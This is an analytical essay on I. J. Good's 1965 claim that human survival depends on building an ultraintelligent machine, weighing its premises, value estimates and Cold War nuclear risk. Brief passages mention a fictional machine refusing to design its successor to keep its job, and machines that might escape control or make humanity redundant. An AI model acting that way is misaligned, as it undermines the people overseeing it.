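# I. J. Good's claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early

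## Good, the 1965 paper and its opening sentence

I. J. Good (1916–2009), a British statistician who had worked as a codebreaker in the Second World War, opened his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good named no threat that the machine would avert. The paper's second sentence is about the need to understand the human brain.

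Most people who know of Good know him for a different passage, two pages later, where he argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid growth in machine ability that would leave human intelligence far behind. Writers who worry about artificial intelligence often quote this passage. The paper opens with the claim that humanity needs the machine early, though readers who come to it from those writers' work expect Good to urge caution. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that people who discuss Good almost always leave out the survival claim. Vernor Vinge, for example, leaves it out of his essay *Technological Singularity*, where he quotes the explosion passage and then skips to Good's forecast that the machine would probably arrive within the twentieth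 century.

### Good's career

Good was born on 9 December 1916, according to both his own curriculum vitae, which Virginia Tech (2004) hosted, and *Good, Irving John*, the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography entry by the statistician D. R. Cox (2013), which lists the birth certificate among its sources. Barrat gives the year as 1915 and puts Good's age at 52 when he moved to Virginia in the summer of 1967, but he was 50. Good's parents, Jews from Russian Poland who had settled in London, named him Isidore Jacob Gudak.

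Good studied mathematics at Jesus College, Cambridge, where he took his degree in 1938 and completed a doctorate in 1941. On 27 May 1941 he reported to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and served there until 1945 as the main statistician under Alan Turing and two later chiefs, including the mathematician Max Newman. Newman then recruited him to the University of Manchester, where Good lectured on mathematics and electronic computing from 1945 to 1948 while Newman's group was building one of the first computers to store its own program. By his own account, Good contributed little to the machine itself beyond about 90 pages of notes.

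Good returned to secret work in 1948 at the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency, and stayed until 1959. He explained why many years later in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996). He did not much like lecturing, Cambridge University Press had turned down his first book, and "the Cold War was heating up", so he thought he could do more good in government service. He may have been less sure of this at the time. Cox reports that in the early 1950s Good called his work at GCHQ pointless but harmless, and said that as a pure mathematician he might have discovered something that bad people could have used to do harm.

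Good worked at the Admiralty Research Laboratory from 1959 to 1962. From 1962 to 1964 he was a consultant in the United States to the Communications Research Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit organisation that does research for the American government. He then returned to England for a three-year research fellowship held jointly at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at Chilton. In July 1967 he became a research professor of statistics at the Virginia Polytechnic Institute, now Virginia Tech. He retired in 1994 and, according to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), died on 5 April 2009, aged 92.

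Good worked for military or intelligence bodies from 1941 until 1964, except during his years at Manchester. He wrote the paper on ultraintelligent machines at the end of that period.

### When Good wrote the paper

The printed paper lists Good's addresses in Oxford and Chilton, but most of the work was older. In a footnote to the title, Good says he based the paper on two sets of talks, the first given in October 1962 at a conference on biocommunications at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the second in January 1963 at the winter meetings of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a "slightly amended version" in May 1964. He thanks a typist at IDA, which fits the dates of his post there.

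It is less certain when Good wrote the opening sentence. The January talk appeared in print as "The relevance of semantics to the economical construction of an artificial intelligence", a title that does not suggest a focus on human survival. The sentence may go back to the talks, or Good may have added it while drafting the paper. Either way, it dates from the early 1960s, so the year on the volume is a little misleading.

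Some bibliographies date Good's paper to 1965, following the copyright line, and others to 1966, following the publisher, but they mean the same text. The paper is a chapter in the sixth volume of a series of computing surveys, *Advances in computers. Volume 6* (Alt and Rubinoff, 1965), which is copyright 1965. The publisher's web page for the book (Alt and Rubinoff, 1966, *Advances in Computers*) gives the publication date as 1 January 1966, which looks like a placeholder for the year alone.

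The first talk took place in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came closer to nuclear war than at any other time, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. The two countries had been allies against Germany but became rivals after 1945. Both built nuclear weapons, a single one of which can destroy a city, and the bombers and missiles to deliver them. Neither had a dependable defence against these weapons, so each threatened to destroy the other in return if attacked. Such a threat works only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to carry it out. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, claimed in a 1962 speech that the Western alliance could take a massive surprise attack and still have the power "to destroy an enemy society if driven to it". He later called this ability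 "Assured Destruction", as in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. As long as both governments believe the threat and act rationally, neither attacks, because attacking would be suicidal. But a false alarm, a misjudgement or a local war that spreads could still start the nuclear war that both want to avoid. In the autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began to place nuclear missiles in Cuba, 90 miles from the United States, and President Kennedy demanded their removal.

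### The intelligence explosion

Good's argument for the explosion takes up a single paragraph. It has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be a far better designer of machines than any engineer.
3. It could therefore design machines better than itself. These could design better ones again, and human intelligence would be "left far behind".

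Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control (the control proviso).

Much of this follows from the definition. Good requires the machine to surpass the cleverest person in every field, so a machine that beat all mathematicians and chess players but designed computers badly would not count as ultraintelligent. The third step does not follow from the definition alone, because a machine could be better than people at design and still be unable to improve on its own design. Good does not discuss this gap, but there is a natural argument for the step. Human engineers, by assumption, built the first ultraintelligent machine, so a far better designer ought to be able to build a better one, unless the first is already near the limit of what anyone could build. Good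 wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but did not estimate how quickly one generation of machines would follow another.

Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, had said on television in August 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people can already produce human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. He took Bowden's remark to show that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could instead improve itself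 gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Good had these ideas before 1965. He refers the reader to his earlier writings, the oldest of which is a book review from 1951. In another, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a report for IBM, he wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur once a machine was good enough to design a better one.

### What most of the paper is about

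The paper is 58 pages long, and the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of them. The longest section, about twenty pages, is on groups of neurons. Good told Banks that he wrote the paper in response to a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb and to the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network he had evaluated for IBM. He did not mention the Cold War as a reason for writing the paper, though earlier in the interview he had mentioned it as a reason for joining GCHQ.

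Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a very large set of neurons that fire together for up to half a second while damping down the rest of the cortex. An assembly might stand for a word or a familiar phrase. Good modified this theory by adding "subassemblies", smaller and more tightly connected groups of neurons within an assembly. He supposed that when an assembly tires and breaks up, subassemblies within it stay active, typically for about ten seconds. Which assembly fires next then depends on current sensory input, the assembly active now, and the subassemblies still active from the last few moments.

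Good illustrates the idea with A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. If Aitken's brain has one assembly for each digit, the assembly for 6 cannot by itself determine the next digit, because different digits follow 6 at different places in pi. The leftovers from the last six digits can determine it, as 415926 determines 5, provided that no run of six digits occurs twice in the stretch he has learned.

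From here Good moves to meaning. On his account the meaning of a statement, for the person who hears it, lies in the subassemblies that the statement leaves behind, since these affect what the person will think next. He offers a formula as a first approximation. Let *s* be the statement, *A* a possible next assembly, *S* the sequence of assemblies so far and *G* the hearer's frame of mind. The meaning of *s* is then the set of values, for every *A*, *S* and *G*, of

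log [ P(*A* | *S*, *G*, *s*) / P(*A* | *S*, *G*, not-*s*) ].

In words, Good compares how likely each next thought is after the hearer is told *s* with how likely it is after the hearer is told that *s* is false. A statement that made no difference to any later thought would have the value zero throughout, and so no meaning for that hearer. Good calls this quantity a weight of evidence. He learned to use it from Turing at Bletchley Park.

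Good thought meaning mattered to building a machine because it could reduce the cost. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, which people would teach by reward and punishment, much as they teach a child. He also expected it to be extremely expensive. He wrote that one might simulate all the neurons of a brain for a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each, but he doubted that anyone would raise more than a small fraction of that sum. So he looked for savings, and he thought the brain makes a large one by storing meanings instead of wordings. Suppose each proposition can be stated in a hundred ways, a number Good admits is a pure guess. A brain that stored meanings would need one link to record that two propositions belong together, whereas a brain that stored wordings would need 100 × 100, or 10,000.

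This is a theory of memory and language with an engineering purpose, and Good hoped it would be useful to psychologists even if the first ultraintelligent machine turned out to have no neural network. It does not support the survival claim. Good comes back to survival in the second section, where he estimates what the machine would be worth and remarks that it would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". He does not say there what humanity would otherwise die of, or how the machine would prevent it. In his conclusions he repeats the forecast of an explosion and adds that it will transform society in an unimaginable way, but he does not return to his opening claim.

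## What the opening sentence claims, premise by premise

Good never argued for the survival claim, so anyone assessing it has to reconstruct the argument from the wording of one sentence and from remarks elsewhere in the paper, mostly about money.

### "Survival", "depends" and "early"

Good's phrase "the survival of man" could mean that the human species does not die out, that civilisation continues, or that humanity lasts indefinitely. A war that killed nine people in ten might end civilisation but leave the species alive, so more disasters threaten civilisation than threaten the species. Good later describes the machine as offering a good chance of "surviving indefinitely", which suggests that he was thinking of the very long run.

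Even a small yearly risk of extinction makes extinction almost certain in the very long run if the risk never falls. If the background risk, meaning the yearly chance that something other than the machine destroys humanity, stays at 1 per cent, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five. Good could therefore have been right that humanity would not last without the machine, even if no catastrophe was close in 1965. His claim that it must be built early would be harder to justify, because at 1 per cent a year a short delay adds little risk.

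Taken strictly, "depends" means that humanity will not survive without the machine, just as people with type 1 diabetes will not survive without insulin. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the machine would help, as aspirin helps with a headache.

The machine could also be necessary for survival without guaranteeing it. In the paper's second section, where he estimates the machine's value, Good makes the converse claim that humanity would probably survive with it. Neither claim follows from the other, and the case for building the machine depends on both, because its benefit is the difference between humanity's chances of survival with it and without it. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving without the machine, even a perfect machine could raise that chance by only ten percentage points.

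Good may have used "depends" loosely, to mean that humanity's odds of survival would be far better with the machine. He counted himself among those who "define reasoning as logic plus probability", and such a person would probably not claim to be certain that humanity was doomed without one particular invention. The loose reading is easier to defend, but it means the machine has to be compared with everything else that might improve the odds, such as a disarmament treaty.

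"Early" implies a deadline, but Good gives none. It would depend on the danger, which he does not name. His timetable for building the machine hints at how long he thought humanity could wait. He expected that by about 1980 people working very closely with computers would achieve enough to attract large grants for further development, and he thought that a good deal of big talk and small-scale building would have to come before anyone could start to design the machine itself. On this timetable nobody would finish the machine before the 1980s. If Good had expected a catastrophe within ten years, his opening sentence would have implied that humanity was lost. He probably meant something like "within a few decades".

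### The five premises

Five premises are enough to get from Good's sentence to a reason for building the machine:

1. Without an ultraintelligent machine, some danger to human survival will persist.
2. The machine would remove that danger, or most of it.
3. Nothing less than the machine would remove it in time.
4. People can build the machine soon.
5. The machine's own danger is smaller than the danger it removes.

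Read strictly, the survival claim requires only that the danger persists and that nothing less than the machine would remove it in time. It could be true even if nobody could ever build the machine, just as a patient's life can depend on a drug that no one has discovered. The other premises turn the claim into an argument for action. Good clearly wanted people to act, since he called his remarks on the machine's value and its problems "very real and urgent".

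Good states two of the five premises. He says the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving, and he predicts that people would probably build it before the end of the twentieth century.

Good only implies that humanity would remain in danger without the machine. He comes closest to describing the danger when he remarks that the machines might solve the social problems they create as well as those "created by microbes and men", which covers disease and everything people do to each other. Given the paper's date, nuclear war is the obvious candidate.

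Good also implies, by writing "depends", that nothing less would do, and this is the weakest part of his argument. In the extract that Gizmodo published, Barrat takes Good to have thought that humanity faced many looming problems, including the nuclear arms race, and that only better thinking could save it. This makes the premise easier to understand, because if people are in danger from not being clever enough to manage their own affairs, more intelligence is the remedy. But somewhat better thinking might be enough, so it does not follow that the remedy has to be a machine far cleverer than any person.

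Good's view of how useful lesser machines would be changed over time. In his 1959 lecture for IBM, he thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be "really useful" until it was close to a "critical size", after which people would very soon have a great many exceedingly good ones. If so, anyone who wanted much help from machines would have to develop them almost to that size. By his 1965 paper, Good was more hopeful about lesser machines. He wrote that until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, perhaps the best intellectual work would come from people and computers in close partnership, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy in routine calculation and the person imagination. He recalled that Newman had suggested in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper", and he thought a chess player could already do so quite effectively. Partnerships that did the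 best intellectual work might also make the world safer, but Good does not consider this possibility, nor does he discuss treaties or better government.

Good omits the premise about the machine's own danger. The control proviso shows that he knew the machine might be dangerous, but he never compares that danger with the one the machine was supposed to remove. He comes closest when he tries to put a price on the machine.

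### What the machine would be worth

Good wanted to build the machine economically, so he first estimated its value by comparing it with John Maynard Keynes, the British economist who argued that governments should spend more to end a slump. He cited an estimate by a writer named Carter that Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine, being far cleverer than Keynes, must be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning its value could be negative. Because the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he thought "it might not be extravagant" to value it at a megakeynes, or a million times the value of Keynes.

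He doubted that people would pay more than about a millikeynes, a thousandth of the value of Keynes. He joked that even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first. The table compares these sums with his estimate of the cost of simulating every neuron in a brain, converted at the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound.

| | In units of one Keynes | In pounds |
|---|---|---|
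| Keynes | 1 | 100 billion |
| The machine, if its value is positive | 1,000,000 | 100,000 trillion |
| Simulating a whole brain ($100 billion) | about 0.36 | about 36 billion |
| What people might pay | 0.001 | 100 million |

A megakeynes was far more than the whole world produced in a year. The figure makes sense only as the value of humanity's survival over a very long future, and even then it is a guess that Good offers half in fun. But he uses it seriously to argue that a large research budget would be justified even if the chance of success was only about one in a hundred million. (An online transcription of the paper prints the number as "108" and flags the superscript, so 10⁻⁸ is the likely reading.) A millikeynes is a thousand-millionth of a megakeynes, so on his figures spending a millikeynes would break even at a chance of one in a thousand million. At one in a hundred million,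 the expected return is ten times the cost.

This is an expected-value argument, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and comparing the total with the cost. Good held that rational people reason this way. Elsewhere in the paper he cites a "principle of rationality" under which one should maximise expected utility, which is the same calculation with outcomes measured by how good they are instead of in money.

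Good's uncertainty about whether the machine's value would be positive or negative is a serious problem for the argument. He explains it by citing "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". In 1959 he had described the alternatives more bluntly as Utopia or the extermination of the human race. Yet he counts only the good outcome when he calculates what chance of success would justify the budget.

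Both outcomes can be put into the sum. Let *p* be the chance that the money produces a machine, *q* the chance that the machine turns out well, *V* its value if it does, *L* the loss if it turns out badly, and *C* the cost. Then

expected gain = *p* [ *qV* − (1 − *q*)*L* ] − *C*.

Good in effect sets *q* at 1. If a bad machine would do as much harm as a good one would do good, *V* and *L* are both a megakeynes. With Good's cost of a millikeynes and his chance of one in a hundred million, the research is then worth paying for only if *q* is above 55 per cent. If *q* is exactly 50 per cent, the good and bad outcomes cancel and the money is wasted. If *q* is 40 per cent, the expected gain is negative, and a higher chance of building the machine increases the expected loss. When *p* is 1, so that the machine is sure to be built, that loss is about 200,000 times the value of Keynes.

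The stakes are so large that a tiny chance of disaster matters as much as the tiny chance of success that made the machine look worth paying for. The calculation therefore cannot justify building the machine until someone has estimated *q*, which Good did not do. He chose the plus sign only because the machine would probably help humanity survive, which assumes that it would turn out well. He also raises the questions of whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle one when it becomes obsolete, but he assigns no value to either.

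Good could have used the survival claim here. If humanity is going to perish soon anyway, a machine that destroys it takes away only the few years left, so *L* is much smaller than *V*. Good does not draw this conclusion, and how far it holds depends on the size of the two risks.

### Bowden's objection and the price of intelligence

Bowden's objection that it is cheaper to produce a human brain than a machine to match it is also about value for money. A speaker at the engineers' meetings where Good gave his January 1963 talk made a similar point. The objection is plainly correct if a simulated brain costs $100 billion, since nobody would spend that much on the equivalent of one ordinary worker. Good's reply depends on his guess that an ultraintelligent machine would cost twice as much.

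On Good's figures, the second $100 billion would be the best investment in history. A machine of ordinary intelligence would be worth almost nothing compared with its price, but an ultraintelligent machine costing $200 billion and worth a megakeynes would return more than a million times its cost.

Good does not say why the cost should only double. One possible reason is speed. He expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, so a machine that reasoned no better than a person might still do far more reasoning. But speed alone would not give a machine the imagination of the cleverest person, and his definition requires it to surpass that person in every intellectual activity.

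The factor of two matters less than it seems to. Even if ultraintelligence cost a thousand times as much as a simulated brain, the total would be about 360 times the value of Keynes, still a tiny fraction of a megakeynes. The low estimate does matter for raising the money. Good thought people would pay only a millikeynes, or about $280 million, which is less than a three-hundredth of the price of even a simulated brain.

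Bowden's remark also bears on the premise that only an ultraintelligent machine would be enough. If human brains are easy to produce, a world in danger could try to educate more of them, and Good's yardstick shows how much one good brain can be worth. Good could have answered that no one knows how to produce a Keynes to order, and that the machine would be cleverer than Keynes anyway. That answer would show that the machine was superior, but not that the danger required anything so clever.

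### When Good expected the machine

Good made his first forecast in the 1959 lecture, where he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years (roughly 1972 to 1989). The estimate assumed that people would develop one within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. He therefore allowed a substantial chance that it would take more than a century.

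Good gave reasons for and against expecting an early success. He counted against it the huge number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion, though he noted that chimpanzees have almost as many. He also acknowledged that evolution had worked on the brain for a very long time over a wide area, and that making life by chemical means might be easier than making a brain. On the other side, he thought that within ten years electronic parts might be very small, inexpensive, more reliable than neurons and perhaps a million times as fast. He added that engineers could select designs intelligently, while evolution had been wasteful and blind, and that programs on ordinary computers had already had limited success in simulating intelligence. These reasons suggest that the project was feasible, but none of them leads to the figure of 20 years, which Good called a guess.

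By 1965 Good expected the machine to arrive later than he had before. The middle of his earlier range was 1979, but in the 1965 paper he pictured people and computers still working in partnership in about 1980 and using their results to attract grants. He concluded that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention they need make (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which had yet to arrive, and again mentioned the argument that an ultraintelligent machine was a few decades away.

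The 1965 forecast failed, since the century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. The 1959 range had also run out, in 1989, with no machine of the kind Good had described. Because "more probable than not" allows for failure almost half the time, one miss does not show that he reasoned badly. It does matter for the survival claim, because humanity survived the rest of the twentieth century without the machine. Good was wrong if he meant that people had to have it by 2000 in order to be alive in 2000, but the failed forecast leaves the question open if he meant that humanity cannot last indefinitely without it.

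### Other arguments for building the machine

People have given several other reasons for building very intelligent machines, and it is easy to read them into Good's sentence.

One argument for building the machine is profit, on which a company should build it if it will earn more than it costs. Good also wrote in terms of pounds and dollars, but he was estimating what the machine would be worth to the world, and a builder could collect only a small part of that. A high enough cost defeats the argument from profit, whereas someone who believes that everyone will die without the machine has reason to pay almost anything.

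Another argument treats the machine as inevitable. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) would welcome humanity postponing such machines until their safety could be guaranteed, but he thinks history gives little reason to count on this. The machines would give their makers immense power, and an arms race would be hard to resist. Without effective regulation, he expects a gradual, messy series of improvements. People who think this way may conclude that they should prepare for the machine, or even that they might as well build it. Good worried instead that the machine might come too late. If it were certain to arrive in time whatever anyone did, urging people to build it early would be pointless.

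The fear that a rival will build the machine first is probably the easiest to confuse with Good's claim, because both involve danger and haste. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Tegmark (2017) imagines a team that secretly builds a powerful AI after accepting Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The members join because they are convinced that otherwise someone less idealistic will build it first. Tegmark says many leading physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, for much the same reason.

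Good's contemporary Howard Campaigne, a mathematician at the American National Security Agency, wanted the machine built out of pride. In *Time Is*, a talk to a military electronics conference in September 1964, he argued that if people can build a thinking machine, they must, as "a matter of self-respect", just as they had to climb Everest and reach the poles (Campaigne, 1964). He credits Good with the idea of the last invention but doesn't mention survival.

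Good's claim differs from the fear that a rival will build the machine first. Suppose every government and company agreed never to build it, and kept the agreement. Tegmark's team would have no reason to go on, because they feared a machine in the wrong hands. On Good's view, humanity would be in as much danger as before and would have given up the one thing that could save it.

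## The danger: nuclear war in the early 1960s

Most readers take the danger behind Good's opening sentence to be nuclear war, and they are probably right, though there is less evidence for this than one might expect. Good doesn't mention war or nuclear weapons in the paper's 58 pages. The closest he comes is "cerebral atomic reactor", his term for the cortex, whose activity another part of the brain has to keep from running out of control. None of the more than one hundred entries in his reference list has a title about war.

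### What connects the sentence with the Cold War

The best evidence that Good was thinking of nuclear war is a short autobiographical note he wrote in 1998 for a computing award, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant. In it Good quoted the paper's opening sentence and described it as his words "during the Cold War". He had already dated the paper to 1965, so he probably added the phrase to explain why he wrote the sentence. If so, he must have had mainly nuclear war in mind, because little else about the Cold War threatened the survival of the whole species. But he used the phrase in passing, more than thirty years later, and may not have remembered his reasons accurately.

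The timing also fits. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and President Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. He told the public on 22 October, when he announced a naval blockade of the island. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

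Good dates the Los Angeles conference only to October 1962, so his talk may have come before, during or after the crisis. Hardly anyone outside the two governments knew about the crisis until 22 October, so if he spoke before then, he would not have known about it. It is also unclear whether the talk contained the sentence about survival. The first draft has a firmer date, April 1963, and by then anyone who read a newspaper knew how near the two countries had come to war.

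That makes an influence possible, but nobody has shown that there was one. Barrat conjectures that Good might have been thinking of the hostile Soviet Union, the missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the war in Southeast Asia. The last two came too late to have prompted the first draft. Kennedy died in November 1963, seven months after Good finished it, and the United States did not send combat units to Vietnam until 1965.

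Good's division of IDA was a separate branch in Princeton that did mathematical research on codes and ciphers for the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ. His secret work there therefore seems to be weak evidence that he had nuclear war in mind, even though IDA began in 1956 by helping the Pentagon to evaluate weapons and one of its typists prepared the manuscript. Good told Banks that a lot of his own work at IDA was unclassified, but he thought his former employers would prefer him to discuss only his book on estimating probabilities.

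Good's reason for joining GCHQ is also weak evidence that he had nuclear war in mind when he made the claim. He said the Cold War was heating up, but he was speaking of 1948. The Soviet Union did not test its first atomic bomb until August 1949, so he was not yet responding to the nuclear standoff of the 1960s.

We can weigh these facts with a Bayes factor, a term Good introduced in a 1958 paper. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here one hypothesis is that Good meant nuclear war, and the other is that he meant something else, such as disease. He would have used a typist at IDA in either case, so that fact has a Bayes factor of about 1 and favors neither hypothesis. The phrase in the 1998 note has a factor well above 1, because a man worried about epidemics would have had little reason to bring up the Cold War. That phrase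 is most of the evidence for the nuclear reading.

### Dangers other than nuclear war

Good's remark about problems "created by microbes and men" counts against reading him as concerned only with nuclear war, since he put disease first. He had also written about the social effects of intelligent machines in *The Scientist Speculates*, a 1962 book that he edited. In the passage that Barrat quotes, Good expects the machines to make useful political and economic suggestions, which will be needed because the machines will also create problems. The problems he names there are overpopulation, once disease has been eliminated, and unemployment, once robots do the work; he does not mention war.

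Barrat lists the problems on Good's mind as "the nuclear arms race, pollution, war, and so on". This is a reasonable guess about a man writing in the early 1960s, but Barrat quotes no such list from Good, and pollution does not appear in the paper.

Good probably saw nuclear war as the main danger among several. If he meant only the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, much of the reason for building the machine disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. If he meant other dangers too, new dangers can replace old ones as reasons to build it. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus, for example, would fit "microbes and men" better than nuclear war does.

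### What informed people thought the odds were

If Good feared a nuclear war within a few decades, he shared that fear with C. P. Snow, a novelist and former government scientist. In December 1960, in a speech published as *The Moral Un-neutrality of Science*, Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that it was a certainty that within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off". He argued that as more countries made more weapons, accident, folly or madness would eventually set one off. Snow wanted governments to restrict nuclear arms. He admitted that an agreement carried risks, but thought a sane person would choose a risk over a certain disaster. Good's opening sentence can be read as the same argument, with the ultraintelligent machine in place of the arms agreement.

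The philosopher Bertrand Russell also thought that the great powers could not avoid nuclear war by luck forever. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) he compared their policy to "Chicken!", a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Players may survive a few rounds, he wrote, but eventually neither will be willing to swerve. Russell gave no yearly figure for the risk, but his argument holds as long as the risk in each round does not shrink towards zero.

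President Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote in *Kennedy* (1965) that the president later said the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war over Cuba had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". This estimate was for that crisis only, not for the long run.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb and then on early computers, took a longer view in his 1955 *Fortune* essay, *Can We Survive Technology?* He thought technology had outgrown the planet, because weapons now reached across the whole globe and countries no longer had room to keep their conflicts local. In his opinion, banning dangerous technologies would not work, because the same knowledge served useful and harmful ends, and "for progress there is no cure". He expected the trouble to grow until at least 1980, and thought deliberate control of the climate might one day entangle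 countries with one another more thoroughly than the threat of war. Von Neumann offered no odds and no general remedy. He thought people would have to get through by exercising judgement from day to day, with patience, flexibility and intelligence, whereas Good proposed building a machine to supply the intelligence.

These predictions are about different events. One bomb going off by accident would have proved Snow right, even without a war. Kennedy's odds were for war between two countries, which might have begun with conventional weapons. Good's word "survival" suggests the danger was human extinction, and neither man estimated the chance of that.

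### From nuclear war to extinction

People in Good's day disagreed about whether a nuclear war could kill everyone. In a 1955 manifesto, Russell and Albert Einstein reported that the best authorities thought a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, mainly through radioactive fallout. The American strategist Herman Kahn disagreed, and even the worst case he considered left survivors. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he set out outcomes for the United States ranging from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery.

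In the 1980s, scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Neither side had considered this effect, known as nuclear winter. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it would leave a few billion people alive.

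The probability of extinction through nuclear war is the probability that a war happens multiplied by the probability that it kills everyone if it does. The table shows how much the second probability affects the chance of extinction over a century, assuming that both probabilities stay constant and that survivors of one war face the same risk of another.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | If 1 war in 100 kills everyone | If 1 war in 10 kills everyone |
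|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% |

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) collected estimates of both kinds from a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, argued with one another and revised their forecasts. The median nuclear specialist gave an 8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 0.55 per cent chance that they would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 4 per cent and 0.074 per cent. These figures suggest that the specialists expected about 7 in 100 such catastrophes to end in extinction and the superforecasters about 2 in 100, though a ratio of medians is only a rough guide. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear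 war destroys humanity's long-term future within a century at about one in a thousand, counting both extinction and a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

On numbers like these, Good's sentence looks exaggerated if it is about nuclear war alone. If Ord is right, a machine that abolished nuclear war and added no risk of its own would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by about a tenth of a percentage point. That could still be very valuable, but it is far too small a gain to say that survival depends on the machine. Good would have a much stronger case if he meant the survival of civilisation, or if he counted other dangers as well.

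### Six decades without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the sixty years after Good's paper passed without the disaster that Snow and Russell feared. A simple calculation shows how much this should lower estimates of the risk.

Imagine someone in 1965 who thinks that the yearly chance of nuclear war is either 3 per cent or 0.3 per cent, and finds the two equally likely. If the true figure is 3 per cent, the chance of sixty peaceful years in a row is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16 per cent. If it is 0.3 per cent, the chance is 0.997⁶⁰, or about 84 per cent. The peaceful years are therefore about five times as probable on the lower figure, which is a Bayes factor of 5 in its favour. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the higher figure is correct falls from 50 per cent to

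0.161 / (0.161 + 0.835) ≈ 0.16,

or about 16 per cent. (It comes to 16.5 per cent if the risk accumulates continuously instead of once a year.)

Over the sixty years, the imaginary observer's probability of a nuclear war within the next century falls from about 61 per cent to about 37 per cent, which is still a serious danger. This supports Good's premise that some danger would persist without the machine, but gives less support to his claim that the machine was needed early.

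More extreme forecasts fare much worse. If by "certainty" Snow meant a 95 per cent chance of an explosion in every decade, the chance of six decades passing without one was one in 64 million. But Snow was describing an unchecked arms race, and governments did agree to some limits. The peaceful end to the Cuban crisis is hardly evidence against Kennedy's estimate, because a chance of war between a third and a half made peace at least as likely as war.

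The result also depends on the initial probabilities. Someone who initially thought the 3 per cent figure nine times as likely as the lower one would still give it a probability of 63 per cent after sixty years without a nuclear war.

On 27 October 1962 the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, *B-59*, to the surface near Cuba, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction.

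The calculation above ignores these incidents because it counts only wars. Suppose, for illustration, that there were eight near misses in the sixty years and that each had a one in ten chance of ending in war. The average risk would then have been about 1.3 per cent a year, and the chance of getting through all eight without war would have been 43 per cent. Sixty years without nuclear war would not be surprising, even though the risk was more than four times the lower figure in the example. But one can also read the incidents as signs that the safeguards worked, since in each case somebody noticed the mistake or refused to act on it. How dangerous they were depends on what would have happened if a different officer had been on duty, which historians cannot know.

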